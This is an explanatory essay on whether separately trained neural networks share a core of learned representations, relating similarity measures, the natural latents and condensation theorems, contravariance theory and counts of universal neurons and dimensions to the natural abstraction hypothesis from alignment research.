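# Shared core and idiosyncratic periphery: what partial overlap between learned representations says about natural abstractions

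## What does it mean to say that models share a core and differ at the periphery?

When a neural network processes a photograph, each of its layers produces a list of numbers (a vector of activation values), which is that layer's representation of the photograph. Researchers who train several networks separately and compare their representations find them alike in some respects and different in others. One interpretation is that the networks share a core of concepts, which they learn because the world makes those concepts useful, and differ only in a periphery of details peculiar to each network. On this interpretation, the differences are not evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture from AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) that very different minds come to use much the same concepts.

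The shared core is whatever two or more independently trained models represent similarly under a stated measure. A model's idiosyncratic periphery is the rest of its representation.

### Comparing separately trained networks

The vectors in two networks do not match up entry by entry. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the seventeenth neuron in one network's layer has no particular relation to the seventeenth in another's, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. The axes are also partly accidental, because rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged.

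A common way around this is to ignore the individual numbers and compare how each network relates the inputs to one another, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods. Researchers give both networks the same photographs and, for each network, make a table of how similar its representations of each pair of photographs are. The rows and columns of both tables are photographs, so the tables are directly comparable even if the networks differ internally.

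Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs, twelve each of 1,854 kinds of object. They computed a similarity table for each model from its last layer before the output, then broke each table down into 50 dimensions. A dimension is a list that gives each photograph a weight of zero or more. Animals might have high weights in one dimension, and things with a certain colour or texture in another. For any two models, they matched the dimensions one to one, according to how far the same photographs had high weights in both. They repeated this across all the models and corrected for chance agreement to score how consistently each dimension recurs.

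Eighty percent of the models contained at least one dimension from the most widely recurring quarter and at least one from the least recurring quarter. The recurring dimensions tended to group photographs by the kind of object they show. Human raters found no pattern in most of the dimensions peculiar to one model, and the ones they could interpret tended to reflect visual properties such as colour. This result can be read as a shared core and a periphery that differs between models.

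### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The core is of wider interest because of a hypothesis from *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Wentworth (2021). The hypothesis has three parts.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's essay also gives a reason to expect this. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, chaos soon destroys all usable information about their exact positions and speeds, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. These quantities appear in the ideal gas law.

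The human-compatibility claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car". The convergence claim is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures, including artificial ones, learn and use roughly the same summaries. Later work tries to prove some of this as theorems about natural latents, which are variables that explain all dependence between parts of the world and can be recovered from each part alone.

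The parts are separable. The world could abstract well while different minds settled on different summaries of it, or networks could converge on summaries that no human uses. Comparisons between trained networks provide direct evidence only about convergence. They provide some evidence about human-compatibility when researchers include human judgements or brain recordings, and almost none about abstractability.

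Comparisons of learned representations do at least examine models' internal structures, not just their outputs. A commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked whether one could test convergence by checking that different systems make the same predictions and recommendations. Wentworth answered no, because the hypothesis is about internal structures, and two systems with very different structures could produce identical outputs. Klabunde and colleagues likewise note that neural networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations.

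People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone has preferences about the positions of particles. An AI system aligned with human values therefore needs concepts of such everyday things, or something very close to them. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short introduction to the subject, adds that anyone who wants to understand the inside of a trained model has to translate what is there into concepts people already have. Alignment and interpretation both get much easier if capable systems learn human concepts by default. They get only somewhat easier if the shared concepts include gears and trees but leave out most of what people value, so it matters which concepts are in the core as well as whether there is one.

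### What the similarity measures register

Three measures come up again and again in this literature, and they respond to different things.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of a photograph's ten closest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten closest in the other, averaged over all photographs. The score doesn't depend on how much closer these neighbours are than the other photographs, or on how the others are arranged. In a set of 22,248 photographs, ten neighbours are fewer than one in two thousand of the candidates, so the measure is very local. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) relies on it and argues that increasingly capable models converge on one shared statistical model of reality.

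Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of photographs in each model, then correlate the two lists of distances, often by rank. A high score means that pairs far apart in one model are mostly far apart in the other. Only a small fraction of pairs in a large set are close neighbours, so the score mainly reflects middling and long distances, and two models can score well while disagreeing about each photograph's nearest neighbour.

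Centred kernel alignment (CKA) resembles RSA, but it starts from dot products, whereas RSA typically starts from distances (*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, 2025). The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point the same way, so the score depends mostly on the few directions along which a model's representations vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes in a representation outside its top ten principal components, the ten directions of greatest variation. Two models can therefore have a high CKA and still differ greatly in the directions along which their representations vary less.

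RSA and CKA scores track each other, but only loosely. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a paper on comparing networks with brain data, cites a correlation of 0.64 between them across a collection of models. The size of the core that two models share will therefore depend on the choice of measure.

### Three versions of the reading

"The models share a core and differ at the periphery" can mean at least three things, depending on what one divides up.

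Models share a core and differ at the periphery if some features of their representations occur in every model and others occur in only one. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported this pattern early on. It matched units between separately trained networks and found that some features appeared reliably in several networks while others did not. It also found that groups of units in different networks spanned the same small subspaces, although the individual units within a subspace pointed in different directions. Whether two networks have the same feature, and therefore how large the periphery is, depends on whether a feature is defined as a unit or a subspace.

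Dividing the core from the periphery by level of detail gives a different claim, which is that the models agree on broad categories but disagree about the fine ordering inside them. For example, every model might place terriers near one another, but which terriers are closest together would vary. Wentworth defended something close to this under the 2021 essay, when a commenter objected that concepts ought to vary continuously with a system's values and training. Wentworth replied that different clustering algorithms will draw slightly different boundaries around the same data, but still find one of a few distinct groupings and never a continuum between them.

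The evidence is mixed on whether models share coarse or fine structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for chance and found that agreement about near neighbours held up across vision and language models, while the apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. On those results, the fine structure would be the core. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found stronger agreement among larger vision models at both the local and the global scale, as long as the test tolerated some mismatch in the exact similarities. A claim that the core and periphery differ in grain therefore needs to specify whether models share the coarse structure or the fine structure.

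The core and periphery can also be divided by subject matter, so that models agree about some concepts and not others. *Convergence of abstractions* draws a parallel with people, who tend to share "cat" and "pain" but disagree over whether a given colour is blue or green and how "freedom" applies to a given case. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested that other minds can recover a concept if it depends mostly on the thing it refers to, but will struggle if it depends on the evolutionary or cultural history of its users. By that test, "tree" looks recoverable, but "justice" looks much less so because human ideas of justice probably owe a good deal to innate social instincts. This way of dividing core from periphery matters most for alignment, because the core could be large and still omit the concepts people most want an AI system to have.

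A small invented example shows how much these versions can differ. Models A and B are each given four photographs: a black dog, a white dog, a black cat and a white cat. Both encode exactly two features, species and coat colour, on separate axes. In model A, photographs of different species are two units apart on the species axis, and photographs of different colours are one unit apart on the colour axis. In model B, these distances are swapped.

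The two models have identical features, so they agree completely and have no periphery when compared by feature. But the black dog's nearest neighbour is the white dog in model A and the black cat in model B, and the other three photographs change neighbours in the same way, so the overlap between single nearest neighbours is 0. RSA with a rank correlation is 0.5, because the pairs that differ in both respects are the farthest apart in both models. CKA is about 0.47. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

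We can now add a red cup, a blue cup, a red spoon and a blue spoon, arranged identically in both models and far from the animals. Dividing by grain puts the split between animals and kitchenware in the core and the ordering within each group in the periphery. This is only half right, because the ordering within the kitchenware is also the same in both models. Dividing by subject matter puts kitchenware in the core and pets in the periphery. Counting features still leaves nothing in the periphery. So evidence for one version is not evidence for the others, and two models that share many features may still differ in which things they represent as most alike.

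### Saying in advance what belongs to the core

People in several literatures have reached, or come close to, the core-and-periphery interpretation from different starting points, though nobody has set it out as a doctrine. *Contravariance Theory* concludes that RSA and CKA, once corrected for factors irrelevant to the task, reveal a "core task-relevant representational geometry". Mahner and colleagues define their recurring dimensions only by recurrence across the particular models they compared. Wentworth thinks there is a discrete set of natural abstractions and that different minds use different subsets of it. For example, a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island will have no concept of snow, but snow can still be a natural concept. Task relevance, recurrence and the structure of the physical world could all pick out the same core, but that would need to be shown.

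Any two models that are neither identical nor wholly unrelated have some things in common and some differences, so finding a core and a periphery is not evidence for the hypothesis. If its defenders can assign every divergence to the periphery after seeing it, no result could count against the hypothesis.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, illustrates this worry with several cases. A system with a black-and-white camera forms no concept of blue. A system with ample memory can use a lookup table where one with less memory needs a general category. Two systems with different goals in the same simple game divide up the board differently. The essay argues that if defenders explain away each of these cases, they move towards a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems share concepts provided that they are alike in every respect.

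In his reply under that essay, Wentworth rejected most of the proposed excuses for a failure to converge. He said that systems need to interact with mostly the same environment, but need not have similar senses, constraints or goals. He counted a failure to converge across different constraints and goals among the most canonical things that would falsify the hypothesis. He also required the systems to have fairly general-purpose capabilities. That seems reasonable, though it leaves a defender some room to dismiss an awkward result by calling the model too narrow.

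To avoid redefining the core to fit the results, researchers can specify it before measuring: which models and inputs they will compare, which measure they will use, what level of agreement counts as more than chance, and which features, levels of detail or subjects ought to match. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, neighbour overlap rose with capability but reached only 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Without a prior prediction, a defender can call the 0.16 a core and a critic can call it poor agreement. If someone had predicted that neighbours would match for pictures of animals, for instance, and the mismatches had turned up there, the same measurement would have counted against the prediction.

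## What does the theory of natural latents require models to share?

To predict what belongs to the shared core, we need a reason why certain information must appear in every model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer one with a theorem about two idealised agents. Under the theorem's conditions, both agents' models must contain certain information. The theorem doesn't limit how much the rest of the two models can differ.

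### Two agents with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable parts of an environment, X₁ and X₂, which could be two patches of a photograph or the state of a machine today and tomorrow. Their models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables ("latents") to explain the observations. Latents are quantities that nobody observes directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that different models can make identical predictions.

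Each agent's latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. For example, the early rolls of a die with unknown bias help you predict later rolls because they are evidence about the bias. Once you know the bias, the early rolls no longer help, so the bias mediates between the early and later rolls. The mediation error is the number of bits of information that X₁ still provides about X₂ once you know the latent.

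A latent Λ is redundant if you can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can tell the colour from any one patch. Certainty is rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε and require H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observable Xᵢ. The conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ) is the average number of bits you would still need to specify Λ after seeing Xᵢ.

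A natural latent satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Temperature is approximately a natural latent over the chunks of a gas at equilibrium, because the detailed states of distant chunks are independent given the temperature (mediation) and any large chunk gives an accurate estimate of the temperature (redundancy).

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. The exact case has a short proof. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the mediator, and you can compute the redundant latent from either one and get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant, so the redundant latent has just one possible value for each value of the mediator.

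When the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator determines the redundant latent to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with coin flips. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so the mediation error is zero. The first median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins so close to fair that either side could easily come up more often. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

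The median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the two batches have in common. But it must still be recoverable, to within the same 0.12 bits, from any latent that makes the batches independent. Under the theorem, the core therefore includes everything redundant, whether or not it explains much of what the batches share.

It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. It is also the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other redundant latent. So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, for any mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell call this guaranteed translatability.

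Only natural latents guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chooses. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that this is useful in practice because simple conditions on a human's concept would let us conclude something about the inside of a network.

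### How much the theorem leaves free

Suppose X₁ consists of one random bit W and 1,000 further random bits N₁, while X₂ consists of the same W and 1,000 unrelated random bits N₂. W on its own is an exact natural latent, because both observables contain it and they are independent given W.

But Alice's latent could be (W, N₂) instead of W alone, and Bob's could be (W, N₁). Alice's latent contains all of X₂, so once it is known, X₁ adds no information about X₂, and the latent mediates. Bob's latent mediates because it contains all of X₁. Alice and Bob make identical predictions and meet the theorem's conditions with no error. Each latent holds 1,001 bits, but the only bit they share is W.

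The argument would be the same with a million private bits instead of 1,000, so the theorem doesn't limit the size of the periphery. It does set a minimum for the shared core, because both latents must contain W.

If both latents were natural, they could not differ like this, because each would be both a mediator and redundant, and so would determine the other. Alice's (W, N₂) fails the redundancy condition by 1,000 bits, because X₁ contains no information about N₂. Every exact natural latent over these two observables is equivalent to W, though agents might label its values differently, with one writing 0 where another writes 1.

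The expected size of the periphery therefore depends on whether trained systems use natural latents or larger mediators that contain them. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect the former. A system with limited bandwidth has an incentive to pass on as little information as the task requires, and the natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system with unreliable inputs will tend to track information that it can find in several places. These reasons are plausible but not proven, and they conflict with other incentives. For example, a vision model that has to tell one dog from another may need a marking that appears in only one patch of the photograph.

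### When there is no good natural latent

The theorem is also uninformative if the observables have no good natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ copy it, with a 10% chance of a flip. As a latent, X₁ mediates perfectly, but it can't be recovered reliably from X₂, so it misses redundancy by 0.47 bits. A constant latent is trivially redundant, but it explains none of the correlation, so it misses mediation by 0.53 bits. A third candidate is a hidden fair bit of which X₁ and X₂ are both noisy copies, each with about a 5% chance of a flip.

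| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Larger redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 |
| X₁ itself | 0 | 0.47 |
| A hidden bit behind both | 0 | 0.30 |

The theorem guarantees only that another agent's mediator determines the hidden bit to within 0.60 bits (twice 0.30). That is a weak guarantee for a one-bit variable, even though the hidden bit looks like the best candidate.

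*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this example to older results in information theory. There are three ways to measure what X₁ and X₂ share. The first is the common information that Alice and Bob can extract with certainty when each looks at one observable, which is 0 bits. The second is the mutual information, the average amount you learn about one observable from the other, which is 0.531 bits. The third is the information that the simplest variable explaining the whole correlation carries about the pair, which is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if all three numbers are equal.

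This almost never happens with noisy data. If X₂ copies X₁, all three measures are 1 bit. If a fresh coin toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the amount that both sides can extract with certainty drops to zero. So for realistic data the theory has to deal with approximate natural latents.

A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how good the approximation can get. Its redundancy error includes only the information the other observable could still provide about the latent. For any probability distribution, the two redundancy errors add up to the mediation error plus any information the latent holds about the observables beyond what they share. In the private-bits example above, Alice's latent holds 1,001 bits, the observables share one, and the mediation error is zero, so the redundancy errors total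 1,000 bits.

According to the same post, if two noisy measurements follow a bell curve and are almost identical, a latent that explains all their correlation has a redundancy error of nearly half a bit per measurement. The error disappears only if the measurements are exactly identical. Similarly, if Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the die, Bob's run adds about half a bit to what Alice knows about the bias, however long the runs are.

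Half a bit matters less as the latent carries more information. If you start with no idea of a coin's bias, 1,000 flips give you about four bits of information about it, and a million flips give you about nine. Two models can therefore disagree somewhat about even a very natural concept. A disagreement much larger than the noise in the data would need another explanation.

### The assumptions and trained networks

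Trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem does not hold in general for agents whose predictions are merely close. Wentworth and Lorell showed this themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it works, so that the output copies the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, Bob's is empty, and both are natural to within a tiny error.

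Commenters under the post doubted that this was a defect. They argued that a small update should be able to change an agent's latents, since a short scientific paper can completely change how researchers divide up a subject. One pointed out that two systems trained on slightly different data are unlikely to differ in the way Alice and Bob do. Both points seem right, but neither shows which kinds of small difference are harmless.

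Two results partly repair this problem. If Alice and Bob both construct their latents by a particular resampling method, they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* adds that if a latent stays natural as the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is natural for each distribution separately. Still, in a 2025 comment thread under *Natural Latents*, the authors' side conceded that the agreement condition is not robust to approximation.

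Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove a similar result for types of network used in practice, including image classifiers and language models like GPT-2. These networks turn an input into a vector, compare it with one vector for each possible output, and convert the scores into probabilities. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their input vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. This requires the vectors to vary in every direction of the space, which is easy to satisfy when there are many more possible outputs than dimensions. Exact agreement therefore leaves hardly any room for a periphery in the layer that produces the input vectors, beyond stretching and rotation.

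However, Nielsen and colleagues also prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are similar. For example, a classifier that is nearly always confident and correct groups its inputs into a cluster for each class, near that class's output vector. A second network could rearrange the classes, moving each cluster together with its output vector, so that "cat" is next to "truck" instead of "dog". It would still give the correct class nearly all the probability. Only the tiny probabilities of the wrong classes would change, and these barely affect the KL divergence. As the output vectors get longer, the divergence goes to zero, but the two arrangements remain as different as before.

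The same researchers found substantially different representations in networks of similar accuracy trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, apparently for much the same reason. They then defined a stricter distance between predictions, one that accounts for the relative probabilities of unlikely answers, and proved that networks close by this measure have similar representations. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and also more alike internally. Comparing two models' accuracy is therefore a poor check of the "same predictions" assumption, which requires comparing their whole probability distributions, including the probabilities of unlikely answers.

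Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Suppose a video shows a street with a shop sign. If X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of the picture, the lettering on the sign appears in only one half. If they are two successive frames, both contain the lettering, and it becomes part of the natural latent. The theorem applies to either division, but the core contains different information in each case. Anyone testing the theorem on networks has to choose a division and justify it.

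The mediation condition is also demanding for a trained network. A classifier may discard much of what connects two patches of a photograph, such as the direction of the light, if that information doesn't help it predict the labels. Its representation then doesn't mediate between the patches, so the theorem doesn't apply. Small errors can also add up. The proven bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping 1,000 die rolls into two batches of 500 instead of treating each roll as an observable.

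Another gap is whether a deterministic approximately natural latent exists wherever one with a random component does. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that it does when they first announced *Natural Latents*, but the proof had a fatal flaw. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* treats the question, which has a $500 bounty on it, as open except in the bell-curve case.

Finally, the function that takes Bob's latent to Alice's can be very complicated. Bob could store W as two bits, a random bit R and a second bit that equals R when W is 0 and differs from R when W is 1. Together they determine W exactly, but neither bit on its own is correlated with W, and no linear readout of the pair recovers it. Neighbour overlap, RSA and CKA could therefore all be low for two models that both contain the natural latent. This makes a low score weak evidence against the theorem's conclusion,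 but it also means the latent could be hard to find in a real network.

### Condensation: agreement about the details as well

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) starts from a similar question and gives a stricter answer. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to make the pile as light as possible, whatever the visitor asks. It helps to put information that several answers share into one notebook with several tags, and to keep everything else out of that notebook.

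In the mathematical version, the questions are the observables and the notebooks are latents. The weight of the pile is always at least the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two words from that topic. If you store the three words separately, answering a question about the first two requires reading four bits, because you read the topic twice, although the two words together contain only three bits of information. If you store the topic once, tagged for all three words, and one more bit for each word, every question requires reading exactly the minimum number of bits.

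The private-bits example shows how condensation differs from the natural latents theorem. The perfect arrangement puts W in a notebook with both tags, N₁ in a notebook for X₁ and N₂ in a notebook for X₂. If Alice puts her latent (W, N₂) in the notebook with both tags, the clerk has to read the 1,000 irrelevant bits of N₂ to answer a question about X₁ alone. Alice's latent is therefore badly organised by the standard of condensation, even though it satisfies the mediation condition.

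Eisenstat's agreement theorem also covers the private notebooks. Suppose two agents each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any set of those observables, each agent has a collection made up of its latent for that set and its latents for all larger sets that include it. Each agent's collection determines the other's. So Alice and Bob must agree about N₁ and W taken together, but not necessarily about N₁ alone. For example, one of them could write N₁ with every bit reversed whenever W is 1, and the combined information would be the same.

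Information private to one observable is therefore different from information private to one model. N₁ appears in only one part of the world, but every well-organised model of that part will contain it. Demski notes that natural latents leave such details out, while condensation can include them. Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* that one can turn a natural latent into a condensation, and that agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

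The stricter conclusion requires stricter conditions. In a perfect condensation, any single observable must determine every latent that carries its tag. With two observables, this again requires an exact natural latent, so the bit with 10% flips has no perfect condensation. If you store the two bits separately, answering a question about both takes 0.53 bits more than necessary. If you store X₁ under both tags, answering a question about X₂ takes 0.47 bits more. These are the same two errors as before. According to Demski, some data have no good condensation, even approximately.

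In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks at looser forms of agreement. One example is a random walk, in which a value goes up or down by one at each step. To model it, you can record the value at a midpoint, then at a point within each half, and so on. An agent who chooses different cut points gets different latents. A few latents in one model together approximately determine each latent in the other, though no two match individually. A comparison that pairs features one to one would miss this kind of agreement, as with the units and subspaces in *Convergent Learning*. Eisenstat also doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene satisfy the stronger conditions, partly because real scenes have structure at every scale, such as a tree, its branches and its twigs. This reservation is serious because much of the evidence about convergence comes from vision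 models.

Little empirical work on condensation exists so far. Kirchner used its cost measure to compare ways of extracting features from language models. Sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are active on few inputs, usually did better than principal components. They did worse when the shared information was a choice among 50 words, because they split it into many separate features. The results also depended on how Kirchner divided the text. With word positions as the observables, Kirchner found shared structure in the openings of children's stories but none in random passages from the web. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters for the shared core, that two good condensations of a network's activity agree.

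### Contravariance: agreement forced by a hard task

The natural latents theorem starts from the world's probabilities and does not restrict how a model stores its latents. *Contravariance Theory* instead considers a network's architecture and the difficulty of its task. Its basic idea is that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to be alike.

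The paper distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match except for order and scale. The first theorem derives strong alignment from weak alignment. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit's output has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove or create a kink. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after negative values are replaced, their kinks must fall in the same places, so the units that produce them must match.

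This applies only to units the task uses, meaning those whose input crosses zero and whose output the next layer reads. Let d be the number of units in a layer and m the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design could solve the task. Then at least a fraction m/d of the units must match. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 600 of them, at least 60% must match, so at most 40% can be peculiar to one network. This result therefore limits the size of the periphery, which the natural latents theorem does not. But nobody has measured m for a real network. The paper argues that m/d is probably not tiny because language models keep improving as their capacity grows, but this is indirect evidence.

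A second theorem extends the result to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer and every layer is minimal (roughly, has no redundant units), then the earlier layers are strongly aligned too, except at parameter settings that a random draw would almost never hit. The paper calls this zippering. It fits an earlier experiment on image classifiers trained from different random starts. Their representations moved apart after each nonlinear step and came back together at the next linear one.

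The weak part of the argument is the theorem's assumption that the networks are almost linearly equivalent at the late layer. Nielsen and colleagues showed that two classifiers can both have very low error without this. In the approximate version, a small mismatch at the late layer can also grow at each step backwards, by factors that the paper doesn't compute. Training doesn't draw parameters at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptional settings, though according to the paper there is no particular reason to expect this. The paper's conclusion that convergence is "mathematically inevitable" applies only to minimal solutions of sufficiently hard tasks, and it is unknown whether real networks or brains are minimal.

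The theory helps explain why similarity measures disagree. A network with three copies of a unit has the same set of features as a network with one copy, but its activations are farther apart along that direction, so RSA and CKA register a difference. The same problem arose in the earlier example of dogs and cats, where the features were identical but had different scales. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the theorem predicts matching units inside each block but not in the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. A unit-by-unit comparison of residual streams could therefore find a large periphery where a linear map would show close agreement.

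Which information has to match also depends on the task. If two networks have to report W, minimal solutions omit N₁ and N₂. If both have to reproduce X₁, all 1,001 bits belong to the core. If one has to reproduce X₁ and the other X₂, W is the only information both need. *Contravariance Theory* distinguishes its claim from the Platonic representation hypothesis on similar grounds. Its theorems concern networks that solve the same task, and it predicts considerably less agreement between networks that learn different tasks from the same world, such as a vision model and a language model.

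## How much do trained networks share when their features are counted?

Nobody can yet calculate the limit that *Contravariance Theory* places on the periphery of a real network. Other researchers have instead counted the features that recur across groups of trained networks. Their estimates of the shared core range from about 1% to well over half, largely because they count different things.

### Counting neurons

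The simplest feature to count is a single neuron. *Convergent Learning* had already found that image networks can span the same subspace with different individual units, so few neurons were likely to match. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted matching neurons across five copies of the language model GPT-2. The copies had the same architecture and training data, which should favour agreement, and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through all five copies and, for each neuron in the first, found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it best.

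With so many candidates, some neurons will correlate by luck. To correct for this, they also rotated each layer of the other copies at random, so that every "neuron" became a mixture of real ones, and found each original neuron's best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best correlation with real neurons minus its average best correlation with mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) were universal, compared with about 4% in the small GPT-2.

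The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that such neurons appear early and that over 80% stay universal at later stages. Removing these neurons, though they are few, made the models' predictions significantly worse.

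The other 99% of neurons may still carry information that every copy has. Suppose one copy has a neuron for French text, and another spreads the same information evenly over 100 uncorrelated neurons. The French neuron then has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the 100, even though their sum reproduces it exactly.

### Counting directions

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, avoided this problem by accepting any weighted sum of another network's activations as a match. They first kept only each feature's strongest response to a photograph, discarding its location. They then used 72,128 photographs to find each layer's principal components, ranked by variance, and counted each component as one dimension.

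To score a dimension, they tried to predict its value on 872 other photographs from a second network's activations, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They fitted the regression on some of the photographs and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on the rest. The dimension's universality score is the median correlation across all the other networks in the set. A score near 1 means that most of the other networks contain the dimension in some linear form.

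Chen and Bonner did this for three sets of trained networks and one untrained set. Eight people had viewed the same 872 photographs in a brain scanner, so Chen and Bonner could also measure how well activity in each person's visual cortex predicted each dimension. A dimension's brain similarity is the average of this measure over the eight people.

| Networks | What varied | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, controlling for component rank |
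|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18 | Starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 image classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50 | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18 | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three trained sets, most dimensions had universality scores near 0 and a small minority had scores near 1, even among the twenty networks that differed only in their starting weights. Chen and Bonner suggest that some of the unshared dimensions could be remnants of the random starting weights that training hardly changed, and others solutions specific to one network.

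Chen and Bonner found universal dimensions at every depth, including the deepest layers they examined. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. The similarity between photographs in these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarity in meaning between captions that people had written for them. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was 0.00.

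The untrained networks also had dimensions in common, because random filters respond in similar ways to broad features of photographs, such as gradual changes in brightness. Among these networks, the more universal dimensions again had higher brain similarity, and the correlation was stronger than in the trained sets. But the shared dimensions had much lower brain similarity than those in trained networks. A high universality score is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept unless the dimension also scores higher than its untrained counterparts on an outside test, such as the brain recordings or the captions.

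Scores also depend on which networks are in the set. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, the count would be a universal dimension of that set. Using the median also creates a sharp cut-off. In a set of twenty networks, a dimension that nine of the other nineteen predict perfectly and ten cannot predict at all scores 0. If one of those ten also predicted it perfectly, the score would be 1. This matters for Wentworth's view that different minds use different subsets of the natural abstractions, because a concept that a large minority of networks had learned would count as idiosyncratic.

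### Why ten dimensions can be enough

In the paper's best-known result, Chen and Bonner cut each network down to its five or ten most universal dimensions and recalculated its RSA score, which compares pairwise distances, with human visual cortex. The scores hardly fell, and in all three trained sets they rose slightly. They concluded that a small core of universal dimensions accounts for most of the measured similarity between these networks and the brain. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, a reader called the work "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

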